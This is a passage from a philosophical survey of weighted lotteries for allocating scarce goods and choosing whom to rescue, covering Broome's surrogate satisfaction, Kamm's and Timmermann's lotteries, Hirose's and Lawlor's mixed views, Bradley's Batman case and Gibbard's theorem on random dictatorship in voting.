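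Broome argued against restricting lotteries to exact ties because this would make any difference in the strength of claims, however tiny, matter more than the fairness of giving someone a chance. He thought fairness was too important for that. Piller likes the argument but admits that an opponent would say it begs the question. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, adds that exact ties are so rare that lotteries would almost never have a use. If we instead toss a fair coin whenever the difference is too small to settle the matter, at some point a very minor fact will still decide who gets the good.

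A lottery whose odds change gradually avoids this jump only if we use it for every difference in strength. Piller's version has a jump too. Someone who gives a shortfall in chances half the weight of a shortfall in results would stop drawing lots when one claim was three times as strong as the other. At that point the weaker claimant's chance would fall from 25% to zero. Piller can answer Hooker, but doing so gives up some of the smoothness that made weighted lotteries attractive.

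### Measuring the strength of a claim

It is also unclear where a number like 2 comes from. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argued in 2015 that the right odds are almost impossible to calculate, so fairness can't require us to use them. If Ann needs a medicine to live and Bryant needs it to save a finger, her claim is clearly much stronger, but we can't work out the odds from that. If Charles needs it to save an arm, he should have a better chance than Bryant, but it is just as hard to say how much better.

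Sharadin replies that the objection would also count against sharing grain in proportion to claims, which few people doubt we should do, because the formula for sharing grain needs the same numbers as the formula for a kidney lottery. The formula also depends only on the relative strength of the claims. If two patients will both die without the medicine, we can see that each should have a 1/2 chance without measuring how strong either claim is.

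In harder cases, Sharadin separates what fairness requires from what must be true for anyone to do it. On one view of rational belief, people should use Bayes's rule to update their exact degrees of confidence, but hardly anyone knows exactly how confident they are. People don't usually think this refutes the rule. Those who can't follow it exactly look for a workable approximation, and we can do the same with Broome's rule.

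This is a good answer to the claim that the theory is false, but it helps the hospital less. Sharadin says every plausible theory needs a way to measure claims, because every theory has to cover goods that can be divided, like grain. That may be so, but someone who always gives a kidney to the stronger claimant needs to know only whose claim is stronger. For goods that people can't share, the lottery therefore requires more information than that rule does.

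Mistakes about the strength of claims do less damage in a weighted lottery than under a rule that always favours the stronger claim. If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bryant's but the hospital judges it to be 1.8 times as strong, her chance in the lottery falls from 66.7% to 64.3%. If the hospital always favoured the stronger claim, a small error about two nearly equal claims could take away a patient's whole chance.

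Piller thinks some claims are easy to measure, as when one worker has put in nine hours and another has put in one. For an arm against a finger, Piller would put the stronger claim's share at anywhere from about 75% to 98%. One could draw a number at random from that range and use it as the stronger claim's chance. But if every number is equally likely, this is the same as giving the stronger claim an 86.5% chance, so the rough judgement becomes a precise one.

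Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also argued that Broome ruled out the methods that might have helped, such as asking an authority or following a rule. Sharadin agrees that Broome could accept neither but sees no reason to give up the theory. Piller thinks this concession is unnecessary, since Broome said only that experts might be biased and never denied that they could judge how strong a claim is.

### Whether fairness comes down to claims

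Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, raises a different doubt. If fairness consists in satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, we need to know what claims people have before we can ask what is fair. We then cannot use fairness to decide who should have claims, or how to distribute things that nobody is owed. Tomlin also argues that, on this view, people have no claim to fair treatment itself, and nobody wrongs them by treating them unfairly.

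In one of Tomlin's examples, a divorced father leaves his younger daughter out of a trip to the zoo. He doesn't take the neighbour's daughter either, but only his own daughter seems to have a complaint. If neither girl has a claim to the trip, Broome's theory does not explain the difference. We could say that the daughter has a claim to whatever her sister gets, or a claim to fair treatment from her father. Both answers seem natural, but they use equality or fairness to explain why she has a claim at all.

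Tomlin concludes only that the relationship between fairness and claims is more complicated than Broome suggests. Even this limits the formula, which turns claims into odds but can't be used to decide who has a claim, or whether, for instance, being affected by an AI system gives someone a claim to help control it.

### What a chance does for the person who loses

The phrase "surrogate satisfaction" suggests that a chance of a kidney is a substitute for a kidney. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager held a similar view, that a lottery divides an indivisible good by giving everyone an equal share of the probability. Piller says many writers, including Peter Stone and Tim Henning, have wrongly attributed this view to Broome. Dividing the chances of getting a kidney between two people differs from dividing a loaf because the whole kidney still goes to one of them.

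On Piller's reading, a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally. This is true whether or not a chance is good for the person who has it, and it doesn't mean that the lottery partly satisfies anyone's claim to the kidney. Piller also corrects the belief that Broome always wants a weighted lottery when claims differ. Broome recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

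This makes the theory easier to defend, but it does not fit Broome's words perfectly. He wrote that a lottery helps only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of the person's *claim*, and Piller has to say that Broome used the phrase in two senses. Lazenby ranks fair chances below fair results, but he still thinks that entering a claim in a lottery satisfies it in a way. Otherwise, he argues, it is hard to explain why someone who has already had a chance should let someone else have the next one.

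Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues that we have no good reason to believe in a duty to hold lotteries, even between two people with equal claims. He first attacks the idea that chances are substitute goods for the losers. Suppose several hungry people want a single can of food, and someone hands out can openers before deciding who gets it. Everyone has a reason to take an opener, but having one is no consolation to those who don't get the can. Likewise, people want a high chance in a lottery because they want to win, which doesn't show that the chance benefits those who lose.

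A second example compares a coin toss with a rescuer who has already written down the name of the person to save. If B thinks the paper is as likely as not to have his name on it, he has no reason to pay for a toss. If he thinks it slightly more likely than not, he should hope that the rescuer uses the paper. But if the chance a toss gives him were a good in addition to survival, it could make up for a slightly lower probability of surviving, and Henning considers this nonsense. Someone who has just lost a toss would also gladly trade the 50% chance he had for a new draw, however poor the odds.

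These examples are convincing against the idea that a lottery hands out portions of a good. They are less convincing against Broome's view as Piller reads it, because on that reading the chance need not benefit anyone.

Henning then considers the argument that a lottery is fair because it keeps prejudice out of the choice. He replies that other procedures do this too. A rescuer could pick a date at random and save whoever's birthday comes next. If B's birthday is a week after A's, A wins on about 358 of the 365 dates, but the rescuer has shown no bias towards A. Henning thinks that a rescuer with no reason to prefer either person may simply pick one, as we pick a stranger in the street to ask for the time. For a public institution that needs to prove it isn't sexist, he recommends a quota, because with coin tosses, most of the people saved might happen to be men.

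Henning also rejects the idea that the people in danger should agree to a lottery. They would have most reason to agree if they feared that the rescuer would otherwise give them a worse chance. But if giving them a worse chance would be wrong, agreeing out of that fear is like letting someone hit you because he might otherwise do something worse. Henning also doubts that anyone would complain if a ship's captain who had no coin with him just picked.

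Henning concedes that the loser has much less consolation if the rescuer simply picks than if the rescuer tosses a coin. After a toss, the rescuer can say that both people had the same chance, but after picking, the rescuer can say only that the choice was made for no particular reason. Broome would take this difference to show that the toss treats people more equally. Henning would say that people can be treated as equals without having equal chances, as long as nobody acts on a bad reason. His examples seem to show that a private rescuer who picks does nothing terrible, but a toss could still be fairer.

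Even if Henning is right, this doesn't settle what to do about Ann and Bryant. A rescuer may pick between equal claims because there is no reason to favour either, but Ann's stronger claim is a reason to favour her. If the hospital has no duty to give Bryant a chance, it should presumably give Ann the kidney.

### Combining strength with numbers

Broome's rule sets the odds between people whose claims differ in strength, and Kamm's sets the odds between groups of different sizes. Segal asked whether a single measure of social good could support both rules. He assumed that the strength of a claim depends only on how much the person would benefit, and compared two ways of combining people's expected benefits.

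Suppose a good is worth *u* to one person and *v* to another, and the first gets it with probability *p*. A utilitarian who adds up their expected benefits gives it to whoever would gain more. If we add up the square roots instead, small benefits count for relatively more, and the total is

√(*pu*) + √((1 − *p*)*v*)

This is highest when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *u*/*v*, which is Broome's rule. If the good is worth 30 to one person and 15 to the other, they get chances of 2/3 and 1/3, and their expected benefits are 20 and 5. The total is 25, compared with 30 if the first person gets the good without a lottery.

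But adding square roots does not give Kamm's odds. If we can save either two people or one, 2√*p* + √(1 − *p*) is highest when *p* = 4/5, not 2/3. We get Kamm's odds if we multiply everyone's expected benefits together, but then the strength of a claim makes no difference. With one person on each side, the product is *p*(1 − *p*)*uv*, which is highest when *p* = 1/2, whatever *u* and *v* are.

| Case | Adding square roots | Multiplying |
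|---|---|---|
| One person would benefit twice as much as the other | 67/33 | 50/50 |
| Two people against one, equal benefits | 80/20 | 67/33 |
| Five people against one, equal benefits | 96/4 | 83/17 |

Segal prefers square roots. Suppose 100 people are at the north end of an island and 50 at the south end, and a boat can make one trip. With 50 seats or fewer, it will be full either way, and a 2/3 chance of going north gives everyone the same chance of rescue. As the boat gets bigger, going south wastes more seats, so the chance of going north should rise. With square roots, it rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as the number of seats goes from 50 to 100, while with multiplication it stays at 2/3.

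A weakness of Segal's approach is that it gives people weaker claims when they need more of a resource. In one of his cases, a boat can carry either two people who weigh 100 pounds each or one who weighs 200. He says that each of the lighter people has twice the claim to the boat. But the heavier person is in just as much danger and only takes up more room. *To be fair* draws the relevant distinction between the amount of a claim and its strength. For example, Taurek's David needs five times as much of the drug as each of the others, but he needs it just as badly.

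If we treat strength as a separate quantity, there is a simple way to combine Broome's rule with Kamm's:

chance of a group = total strength of its members' claims / total strength of everyone's claims

Suppose we give each group a chance in proportion to the total strength of its members' claims. This rule gives Broome's odds when each group has one person, and Kamm's when all claims are equally strong. Timmermann's wheel gives the same odds as this rule if the width of each person's segment is proportional to the strength of their claim. The rule is also more than an arbitrary mixture of Broome's and Kamm's, because its odds maximise the product of everyone's chances when we raise each chance to the power of that person's claim strength.

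Broome would not accept this formula, since he thinks equal claims call for equal chances whatever the size of the groups. The formula can also give people chances that are out of proportion to their own claims. Suppose Ann is alone with a claim of strength 3, while Bryant and Charles are together with claims of 2 and 1. Each side totals 3, so each gets a 50% chance. Charles is as likely to be saved as Ann, although his claim is only a third as strong. As with Kamm's lottery, the best defence is that everyone has the right influence on the draw, which now means influence in proportion to the strength of their claim.

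### Many weak claims against one strong claim

A more serious problem appears when one group is very large and its members have little at stake. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life or cure a million headaches. Let the claim to life have a strength of 1 and each headache a strength of 0.00001. The headaches add up to 10, so they get a 10/11 chance, or 91%, and the dying person gets 9%.

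Making the headaches weaker only raises the number needed to match a life. At this strength, 100,000 headaches have an even chance against a life, and if each were a thousand times weaker, it would take 100 million. When the headaches add up to more than the life, the lottery still gives the dying person some chance, whereas satisfying the larger total would let him die for certain. But a coin flip would give him a 50% chance, and most people think he should simply be saved.

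Segal's method has the same problem. In one of Kamm's cases, a runaway trolley will kill one person if it goes left and another if it goes right. Going right would also destroy some flowers that many people enjoy. Kamm thinks the flowers should play no part in the decision, but Segal would let them change the odds. If losing the flowers would deprive ten other people of a thousandth of the value of a life each, the trolley should go left with a probability of 50.4%. If a million people enjoyed the flowers that much, the person on the left would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

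One remedy is to disregard claims that are too weak to compete. In the best-known version, which Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2014, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest individual claim on the other side. Voorhoeve adds up the claims that pass this test to decide whom to help, without a lottery, but we can apply the same test before working out the odds. In the table, a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the claim to life.

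| Claims competing with one life | Total strength | Their chance if every claim counts | Their chance with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million headaches (0.00001 each) | 10 | 91% | 0 |
| Ten lost legs (0.3 each) | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Twenty injuries (0.1 each) | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Twenty slightly milder injuries (0.099 each) | 1.98 | 66% | 0 |

The case for the cutoff is good if we consider people one at a time. Each headache sufferer gives up a 91% chance of a cure so that someone else's chance of living rises from 9% to 100%. It is hard to imagine any of them having a serious complaint.

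The injuries in the last two rows differ by only 1%, but because of the cutoff, people with the milder injuries have no chance of being saved and the others have two chances in three. Small measurement errors, which do little harm in an ordinary weighted lottery, can therefore decide whether someone has any chance. This makes Kirkpatrick and Eastwood's objection much stronger against a lottery with a cutoff.

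The cutoff also violates Broome's requirement that weaker claims get some satisfaction. The rescuer would act the same way if another headache sufferer arrived, or another million. C had the same complaint about Taurek's coin toss, although C's life was at stake.

We could avoid the sudden jump by gradually discounting claims more the weaker they are, for example by squaring the strength of every claim before adding them up. The million headaches would then have a chance of only 0.01%, but ten billion headaches would still have an even chance against a life. Squaring would also change the odds in ordinary cases, giving Ann an 80% chance of the kidney instead of 67%.

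## What a weighted lottery costs in lives, and when to stop drawing lots

A cutoff for weak claims can stop headaches from outweighing a life, but it excludes no one when everyone will die without rescue, because all their claims are equally strong. A proportional lottery between saving one person and saving a million others would therefore still give the one person a chance.

Suppose there are *n* people in the smaller group and *m* in the larger. A rescuer who goes straight to the larger group saves *m* people. With a lottery, the rescuer saves *m* − *n* fewer whenever the smaller group wins, so the average cost is *m* − *n* times the smaller group's chance. That chance is *n*/(*n* + *m*) in a proportional lottery and 1/2 with a coin:

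average cost of a proportional lottery = *n*(*m* − *n*)/(*n* + *m*)

average cost of a coin = (*m* − *n*)/2

| Groups | Lives lost on average, proportional lottery | Lives lost on average, coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 250 against 750 | 125 | 250 |
| 1 against 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 against 1,000,001 | about 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row is the worst case for a proportional lottery among 1,000 people. For any total, the expected loss is greatest when three quarters of the people are in the larger group, and it is then an eighth of everyone in danger. The expected loss is always less than *n*, because (*m* − *n*)/(*n* + *m*) is less than 1. Giving one person a chance therefore loses less than one life on average, however many people are in the other group.

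### Saving one person and losing a million

Lawlor objects that the one person might win. The rescuer would then have to let a million people die, since otherwise there would have been no point in holding the lottery. Lawlor thinks this is the wrong result and that the rescuer should have saved the million without a lottery, but he admits he has little more to say to anyone who doesn't share this intuition.

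A defender can reply that this would happen only about once in a million draws, so the average loss is one life. Someone who judges risks by their averages should find the lottery no worse than a procedure that is certain to lose one life. Anyone who finds it much worse must give a disaster more weight than it has in the average. But the worst outcome can't be all that matters, because a coin toss has the same worst outcome and is half a million times as likely to lead to it.

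Ignoring probabilities as small as one in a million would not help the lottery's defender, because the disaster and the lone person's survival are the same event. If the chance is too small for the million to worry about, it is also too small to be worth much to the one. Ignoring small probabilities is also controversial. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, every theory of decision is either too timid about them or too reckless.

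Hirose called the lottery "deceptive" in such cases because it gives the lone person no substantial chance. In *Is Saving More Lives Always Better?*, Reich (2022) replies that the small chance is realistic, not deceptive, and that supporters of the lottery accept the possible loss of lives for the sake of fairness.

The proportional lottery's low average loss of life is less impressive because it comes from giving the lone person a much smaller chance than a coin toss would. Any lottery between a larger group of *m* people and a smaller group of *n* loses, on average, *m*/*n* lives in the larger group for each life it saves in the smaller one. With one person against a million, both the coin and the proportional lottery lose a million lives on average for each one they save in this way.

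So the limit of *n* doesn't answer Lawlor's objection. A better answer is that everyone's equal influence on the draw is what matters, and that this may be worth as much when it gives someone one chance in a million as when it gives David one in six. But this view implies that equal influence can be worth 125 lives, the number a weighted lottery loses on average when the choice is between saving 250 people and saving 750. That is a lot of lives to lose for something people in danger want mainly because it might save them.

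### The Joker's lost form

In these examples, the rescuer knows who is in which group. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, argued that this knowledge should make no difference. In his example, the Joker has captured Alice, Bob and Carol, and will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. The Joker gives Batman a form to choose whether the larger or the smaller group will live. At noon, before the hostages are divided, Batman ticks the box for the larger group, which gives each hostage a 2/3 chance of survival. The Joker then puts Alice and Bob together, loses the form, and at one o'clock asks Batman to fill in another.

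If Batman must give everyone the highest equal chance, he should now toss a coin. Bradley thinks no plausible principle could require this, because Batman knew at noon that things might turn out this way. The case resembles Barnett's unseen die, except that the rescuer has to make the same choice twice.

Bradley argues that Timmermann's lottery fails too. If Batman spins the wheel at noon, each hostage's chance falls from 2/3 to 5/9, for the same reason as in Saunders's shipwreck. If he spins it only at one o'clock, he changes his mind for no good reason. Timmermann had suggested that people would accept a slightly lower chance of survival if it meant that nobody would dismiss their claim at the outset. Bradley answers that Alice would want a chance at one o'clock only because she wants to survive, so at noon she should prefer whatever makes her survival most likely. Timmermann added that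 the reduction in each person's chance of survival shrinks as the larger group grows, but so does the chance that the lottery preserves for the smaller group. With one person against a million, both are about one in a million.

Almeida (2010), in *Chance, Epistemic Probability and Saving Lives*, replies that Batman does learn something new, namely that the Joker has now divided the hostages. Choosing the larger group gave Carol a real chance at noon, but it gives her none at one o'clock. Batman knows that it now gives somebody no chance, even if he hasn't looked to see who. Almeida concludes that Batman should toss a coin whether or not he looks.

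This reply depends on objective chances, not on how likely something is given what a person knows. Bradley had already noted that in a deterministic world even a coin toss can't give anyone an objective chance of a half. Almeida's view also has the odd result that Batman must toss a coin even if none of the hostages knows which group they are in and all three beg him not to. Almeida says morality need not require what self-interested hostages would ask for. That is true, but equal chances are supposed to benefit the hostages, and here all three would reject them.

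Lang and Lawlor (2013) offer a better reply in *In Defense of Batman*. Once Batman chose the larger group at noon, whoever would be in it was out of danger. A coin toss at one o'clock would put Alice and Bob back in danger. Similarly, if Batman had tossed a coin between two hostages and the Joker had then lost the form, it would seem wrong to toss again. In another version, the Joker tears up the form at noon and reveals that he had already divided the hostages. Batman's choice then protected nobody, and Lang and Lawlor think he should give Carol an equal chance.

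Lang and Lawlor's explanation also avoids a consequence that Bradley accepted. He extended his argument to a case in which choosing one of two hostages would also cure a third hostage's sore throat. At noon, all three would want Batman to make that choice, so Bradley thinks the sore throat should still decide who lives at one o'clock. Lang and Lawlor can say that Batman should stick to his decision because he has already made it, even if a sore throat wouldn't normally justify denying someone a coin toss.

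But suppose Batman's pen runs dry at noon and he can't fill in the form until one o'clock. Everyone wanted him to choose the larger group, but he hasn't yet taken anyone out of danger, so Lang and Lawlor's explanation no longer applies. Bradley would still find a change of mind just as absurd. Someone who believes in coin tosses or weighted lotteries can insist that Carol is owed a chance once her place is known, but then whether she gets one depends on whether Batman's pen worked at noon.

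### Deciding who goes in which lifeboat

Hirose's *The New Taurek Problem* describes a case in which the rescuer can choose the groups. A ship with a crew of six is sinking, and it has two lifeboats that hold five people each. The rescuer can reach only one lifeboat but can tell the crew by radio how to divide themselves between the two.

If the rescuer tosses a coin to choose between the two boats, the average number saved is three however the six crew members divide. Hirose thinks there is still a reason to put three people in each boat, because the rescuer is then certain to save three. Taurek cannot accept this reason if he has no way to say that one division is better than another. With Timmermann's lottery, the average depends on the division, but Hirose argues that Timmermann must be indifferent too. Timmermann would have to care about the average number saved to prefer a split of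 five and one, and about the rescuer's attitude to risk to prefer three and three.

| People in the two boats | Average saved with Timmermann's lottery | Each person's chance if the crew draw lots for places |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 4.33 | 72% |
| 4 and 2 | 3.33 | 56% |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 50% |

The last column, which Hirose doesn't consider, suggests an answer. If the crew draw lots for places, each has the best chance when five are in one boat and one is in the other. Timmermann can prefer this division for the sake of each person separately, without adding up lives. As in Saunders's shipwreck, each of the six would have an even better chance if the rescuer skipped the second lottery and went straight to the boat with five.

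So Hirose's problem arises only if the rescuer insists on that second lottery. We can learn little from it about people who end up in unequal groups without a draw.

### What the rescuer has to know

Doucet (2013), in *Playing Dice with Morality*, objects that weighted lotteries demand too much of rescuers. Critics of consequentialism, who propose these lotteries as an alternative, often make the same complaint about consequentialism. If the right act is whatever a correctly weighted lottery selects, a rescuer can act rightly only by holding one, and working out the correct odds is often almost impossible.

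In an example of Bradley's, Raul tosses a coin and it favours the larger group. He then decides that tossing coins is silly and saves the larger group because he has become a utilitarian. On a view that requires him to follow the coin, Raul has done something wrong even though he saves the people it selected, because the coin was not his reason for saving them.

How much a rescuer needs to know depends on the rule and the case. Tossing a coin requires no information about numbers. Saving the greater number requires knowing only which group is larger, while a proportional lottery requires the ratio between them, though a rough estimate is often enough. If three people are in a dinghy and between 40 and 50 are on a ferry, the dinghy should have a chance of between 5.7% and 7%, and nobody has much reason to complain about a mistake within that range. If two ferries carry about 200 people each,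 the lottery is easier, because the odds are close to even whatever the exact numbers, whereas a rescuer who must save the greater number has to count everyone.

Doucet's objection is harder to answer when the rescuer has no time to estimate anything, or when people may be hidden below deck. A defender of the lottery could say that the duty to hold one applies only when there is enough time and information. The lottery would then be mainly a procedure for hospitals and other institutions that know who is waiting, and most of the rescues at sea in this debate would be exceptions. The defender could instead say that a rescuer who rushes to the ferry does something wrong but is not to blame for it, though it is hard to believe that this rescuer has done anything wrong.

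### Drawing lots only when the groups are close

Lawlor would use a lottery in some cases but not others. He observes that one person against two seems like a real dilemma, but one against a million does not. Neither Taurek nor someone who always saves the greater number can easily explain this, since each gives the same answer whatever the difference in size. Lawlor thinks saving more people and giving everyone a chance are both valuable. With one person against two, the rescuer weighs one extra life against one person's chance. With a million against 1,000,001, the rescuer weighs one extra life against a million people's chances, and so should toss a coin.

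Lang and Lawlor argue that Taurek should have accepted that both fairness and the number of survivors matter. He refused to add up deaths because no single person suffers all of them. But no single person enjoys the fairness of a coin toss either, since fairness concerns how different people's chances compare. If we can care about that, we can also care about how many people survive. They give the example of someone who has made equally important promises to six people and can keep either five of them or the other one. It makes sense to keep the five, even though no single person receives all five promises.

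Lawlor did not say exactly when to stop tossing coins. A more precise proposal of Hirose's appears in van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, a thesis that compares several of these mixed views. Suppose that denying someone an equal chance is as bad as losing a fraction *u* of a life. Going straight to the larger group saves (*m* − *n*)/2 more lives, on average, than tossing a coin, but it is unfair to *n* people. The rescuer should therefore toss a coin if *nu* is greater than (*m* − *n*)/2. Rearranging this gives

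*m*/*n* < 1 + 2*u*

So whether the rescuer tosses a coin depends on the ratio between the groups' sizes. If *u* is 1/4, the rescuer tosses a coin as long as the larger group is less than one and a half times the size of the smaller.

Martin Peterson objected to adding up unfairness in this way. Saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 means two survive for each person left behind, just as saving two instead of one does. Peterson doubts that the first choice is a thousand times as unfair. His doubt about Hirose's reasoning is reasonable, but it doesn't affect Hirose's conclusion. The number of extra lives also grows a thousandfold, so under the formula the rescuer should toss a coin in either case only if *u* is more than 1/2.

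Peterson thinks that fairness and the number of lives sometimes cannot be weighed against each other. In such cases, he thinks, saving the greater number and tossing a coin are both neither right nor wrong, so he recommends choosing between them at random. Van Gils rejects this and thinks that conflicting duties can be combined into an overall verdict. Choosing at random between saving the greater number and tossing a coin also amounts to a weighted lottery. If the owner of Taurek's drug gives it straight to the five with a probability of 2/3 and otherwise tosses a coin, David has a 1/6 chance, the same as in the proportional lottery.

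Van Gils proposes putting no limit on adding up claims while also giving weight to other values, such as fairness. An advantage of this solution is that it can handle any number of groups. Its disadvantage for followers of Scanlon is that it can't support his view that one person's grave harm outweighs any number of minor ones.

Under Hirose's formula, the smaller group's chances can drop suddenly. With *u* at 1/4 and 1,000 people in the smaller group, each of them has a 50% chance if there are 1,499 people on the other side and no chance if there are 1,501. If every reduction in someone's chance is equally unfair, a weighted lottery is never the best option, even though it seems a natural way to avoid this drop. Each percentage point that the rescuer moves to the larger group then saves the same number of lives and adds the same amount of unfairness, so if it is worth moving the first point,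 it is worth moving the rest.

To justify a weighted lottery, we have to think that losing the last part of one's chance is worse than losing the first. Suppose the unfairness to a person grows with the square of the reduction in their chance, reaching *u* when they have no chance left. If *u* is again 1/4, the best chance to give the larger group is *m*/(2*n*), which rises from 50% when the groups are equal in size to 100% when one is twice as large as the other.

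| Groups | Smaller group's chance, proportional lottery | Hirose's formula | Squared unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 1,001 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 against 1,200 | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 against 1,600 | 38% | 0 | 20% |
| 1,000 against 2,000 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 against 5 | 17% | 0 | 0 |

The last column has no sudden jump, and it shows when the rescuer should stop drawing lots. But the stopping point depends entirely on *u*. If *u* were 1, so that denying someone a chance was as bad as a death, the rescuer would stop only when one group was five times as large as the other, which is exactly the ratio in David's case.

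Someone who is unsure which view is right can reach a similar pattern without believing in two values. Sung (2022), in *Never Just Save the Few*, argues that even someone who is almost certain that the numbers don't matter shouldn't just pick the smaller group. Saving the larger group is the safer choice because it is permissible even if the numbers don't matter, and required if they do.

This argument doesn't rule out lotteries, because someone who thinks that a lottery might be a duty has no option that is certain to be permissible. Sung suggests that such a person could weigh how likely each view is to be true against how wrong each act would be if it were. That might favour tossing a coin or holding a weighted lottery when the choice is between a million people and 1,000,001, but saving the larger group when it is between a million and one. However, different moral theories have no common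 scale for measuring how wrong an act is, which is the same problem as finding the value of *u*. Sung also considers acting on whichever remaining view one finds most likely, which for most people would mean saving the greater number.

### When the rescue itself may fail

So far, the rescuer has been certain to save whichever group the draw selects. In one of Lawlor's cases, a rescuer can try to save either Smith or Jones from drowning, with a 10% chance of success for Smith and 20% for Jones. Each group is one person, but a fair chance of being selected is no longer the same as a fair chance of survival.

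A referee pointed out to Lawlor that the rescuer could make the chances equal by tossing a coin and, if Jones won, tying bricks to his own feet to make that rescue harder. Smith and Jones would then each have a 5% chance of survival. Lawlor agrees that this is absurd and says Taurek's suggestion was never meant for such cases. A better way to equalize the chances is to try to save Smith two times out of three, which gives each man a 6.7% chance.

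| Procedure | Smith survives | Jones survives | Someone survives | Someone survives if the success rates are 0.01% and 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try to save Jones | 0 | 20% | 20% | 99.99% |
| Toss a coin to decide whom to try to save | 5% | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| Equalize their chances of survival | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0.02% |
| Weight the draw by the chance of success | 3.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 99.98% |

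Equalizing the chances of survival perversely requires the rescuer to try more often to save whoever is harder to save. In the last column, the rescuer would almost always swim towards Smith, who is nearly certain to drown anyway. If Smith's chance then fell to zero, trying to save him would be pointless, and the rescuer would always save Jones instead.

Kamm's and Timmermann's lotteries avoid this if they distribute chances of a rescue attempt. But with one person on each side, they then amount to a coin toss, even when Jones is almost certain to survive an attempt and Smith is almost certain not to. Weighting the draw by the chance of success produces much better results, but it needs a different justification, since Jones's claim isn't stronger just because he is easier to save.

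Lawlor's mixed view does better here. He would toss a coin if the success rates were 19.9% for Smith and 20% for Jones, since this lowers the chance of saving someone by only 0.05 percentage points. If the rates were 0.01% and 99.99%, he would try to save Jones without a toss. When the rates are 10% and 20%, two men who didn't know which of the two they would be would both want the rescuer always to try to save Jones, because each would then have a 10% chance of survival, compared with 7.5% for a coin toss. This is the shipwreck argument again, and it has the same limit, because the real Smith may always have been the weaker swimmer.

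The larger group may also be harder to save. Suppose the rescuer can save one person for certain or try to save five others with a 20% chance of success. Each option saves one life on average, so no lottery between them lowers the expected number of lives saved. With Timmermann's wheel, the rescuer would go to the five with a probability of 5/6, and all six people would have the same 1/6 chance of survival. A coin toss would give the one person a 50% chance and each of the five a 10% chance.

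Someone who always saves the greater number has to decide whether this means the larger group or the larger expected number of survivors. The options are tied on expected survivors, even though trying to save the five has an 80% chance of saving nobody. Whether that matters depends on how we feel about risk. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo had people choose between saving more people with a lower chance of success and fewer with a higher one, and found large differences in how much risk they were willing to take.

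## Lotteries over decisions: random dictatorship, moral parliaments and AI training

Timmermann's lottery, which draws one person instead of a group, also works as a voting rule. Each person writes down the option they most want, somebody draws one ballot at random, and the group adopts the option on it. If *k* of *n* people support an option, its chance is *k*/*n*, the same chance the lottery gives a group of *k* people on a rock. Economists call this rule random dictatorship because one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome.

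A vote differs from a rescue in two ways. A voter who doesn't get her first choice may still get something she likes nearly as much, while the people left on the losing rock drown. Voters can also lie about what they want, but a rescuer can see who is on which rock.

### Drawing one ballot out of a hundred

Suppose 60 people want A and 40 want B. Under majority rule, A wins. Amar (1984) proposed electing legislators by lottery voting, in which one ballot drawn at random decides each district. In his example, which uses the same shares, A has a 60% chance of winning and B has a 40% chance. Each of the 100 ballots adds one percentage point to an option's chance, so a voter who switches from B to A always makes A more likely to win. Under majority rule, her switch would not change the result here. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls lottery voting democratic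 and egalitarian, since everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome, but not majoritarian. Tank and colleagues want the same equal influence in a rescue.

Amar presented the method as a combination of voting, lottery, quota and rotation. It works like a quota when there are many draws. If 100 districts each split 60/40, the larger party would win every seat in an ordinary election. With a draw in each district, it would win 60 seats on average, and between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

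A single decision has no such averaging. The draw satisfies either 60 people or 40, for an average of 52 (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), compared with 60 under majority rule. By the same calculation as in the shipwreck case, people who didn't know which side they would be on would prefer majority rule. The draw looks better when the same people keep disagreeing along the same lines. Over ten such decisions, the 40 would lose every time under majority rule, but with draws their chance of losing all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

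### Why nobody gains by lying

In an ordinary election with three or more candidates, someone whose favourite has no hope often does better by voting for the less bad of the two leaders. Random dictatorship removes this incentive. A voter's ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and then whichever option she named wins, so she does best by naming her true favourite.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which other rules have this property. He considered every rule that takes a complete ranking with no ties from each voter and gives each option a probability of winning. A voter manipulates such a rule if submitting a false ranking gives her a higher expected utility than submitting her true one. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had already shown, independently, that a rule without chance can prevent manipulation only by making someone dictator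 or limiting the possible results to two options.

Allowing chance adds surprisingly little to the set of strategy-proof voting rules, meaning those that nobody can ever manipulate. Gibbard proved that any such rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ballot alone or restricts the result to a fixed pair of options. One such mixture picks two options at random and then holds a majority vote between them.

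Drawing two options at random can produce two that everyone thinks are worse than a third. If we require that an option never wins when everyone prefers some particular alternative to it, and there are at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules left are mixtures of dictatorships. A mixture could still be very unequal, for example by using Ann's ballot nine times out of ten. If we also require the rule to treat all voters alike, we get random dictatorship with an equal chance for each ballot.

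Gibbard took the theorem to show how much we have to give up to rule out manipulation, though it may sound like a strong argument for making decisions by Timmermann's lottery. He gave the draw of one ballot as an example of an unattractive scheme, and he considered every mixture of this kind "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

The theorem also assumes that voters are never indifferent. If the person drawn likes several options equally, the group still has to choose between them, just as a rescuer does when the person drawn belongs to several groups. Breaking the tie by drawing more ballots leads to Random Priority, which can give everybody worse odds than they could have had, as in the case of the two trios and three pairs.

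### The compromise that everyone ranks second

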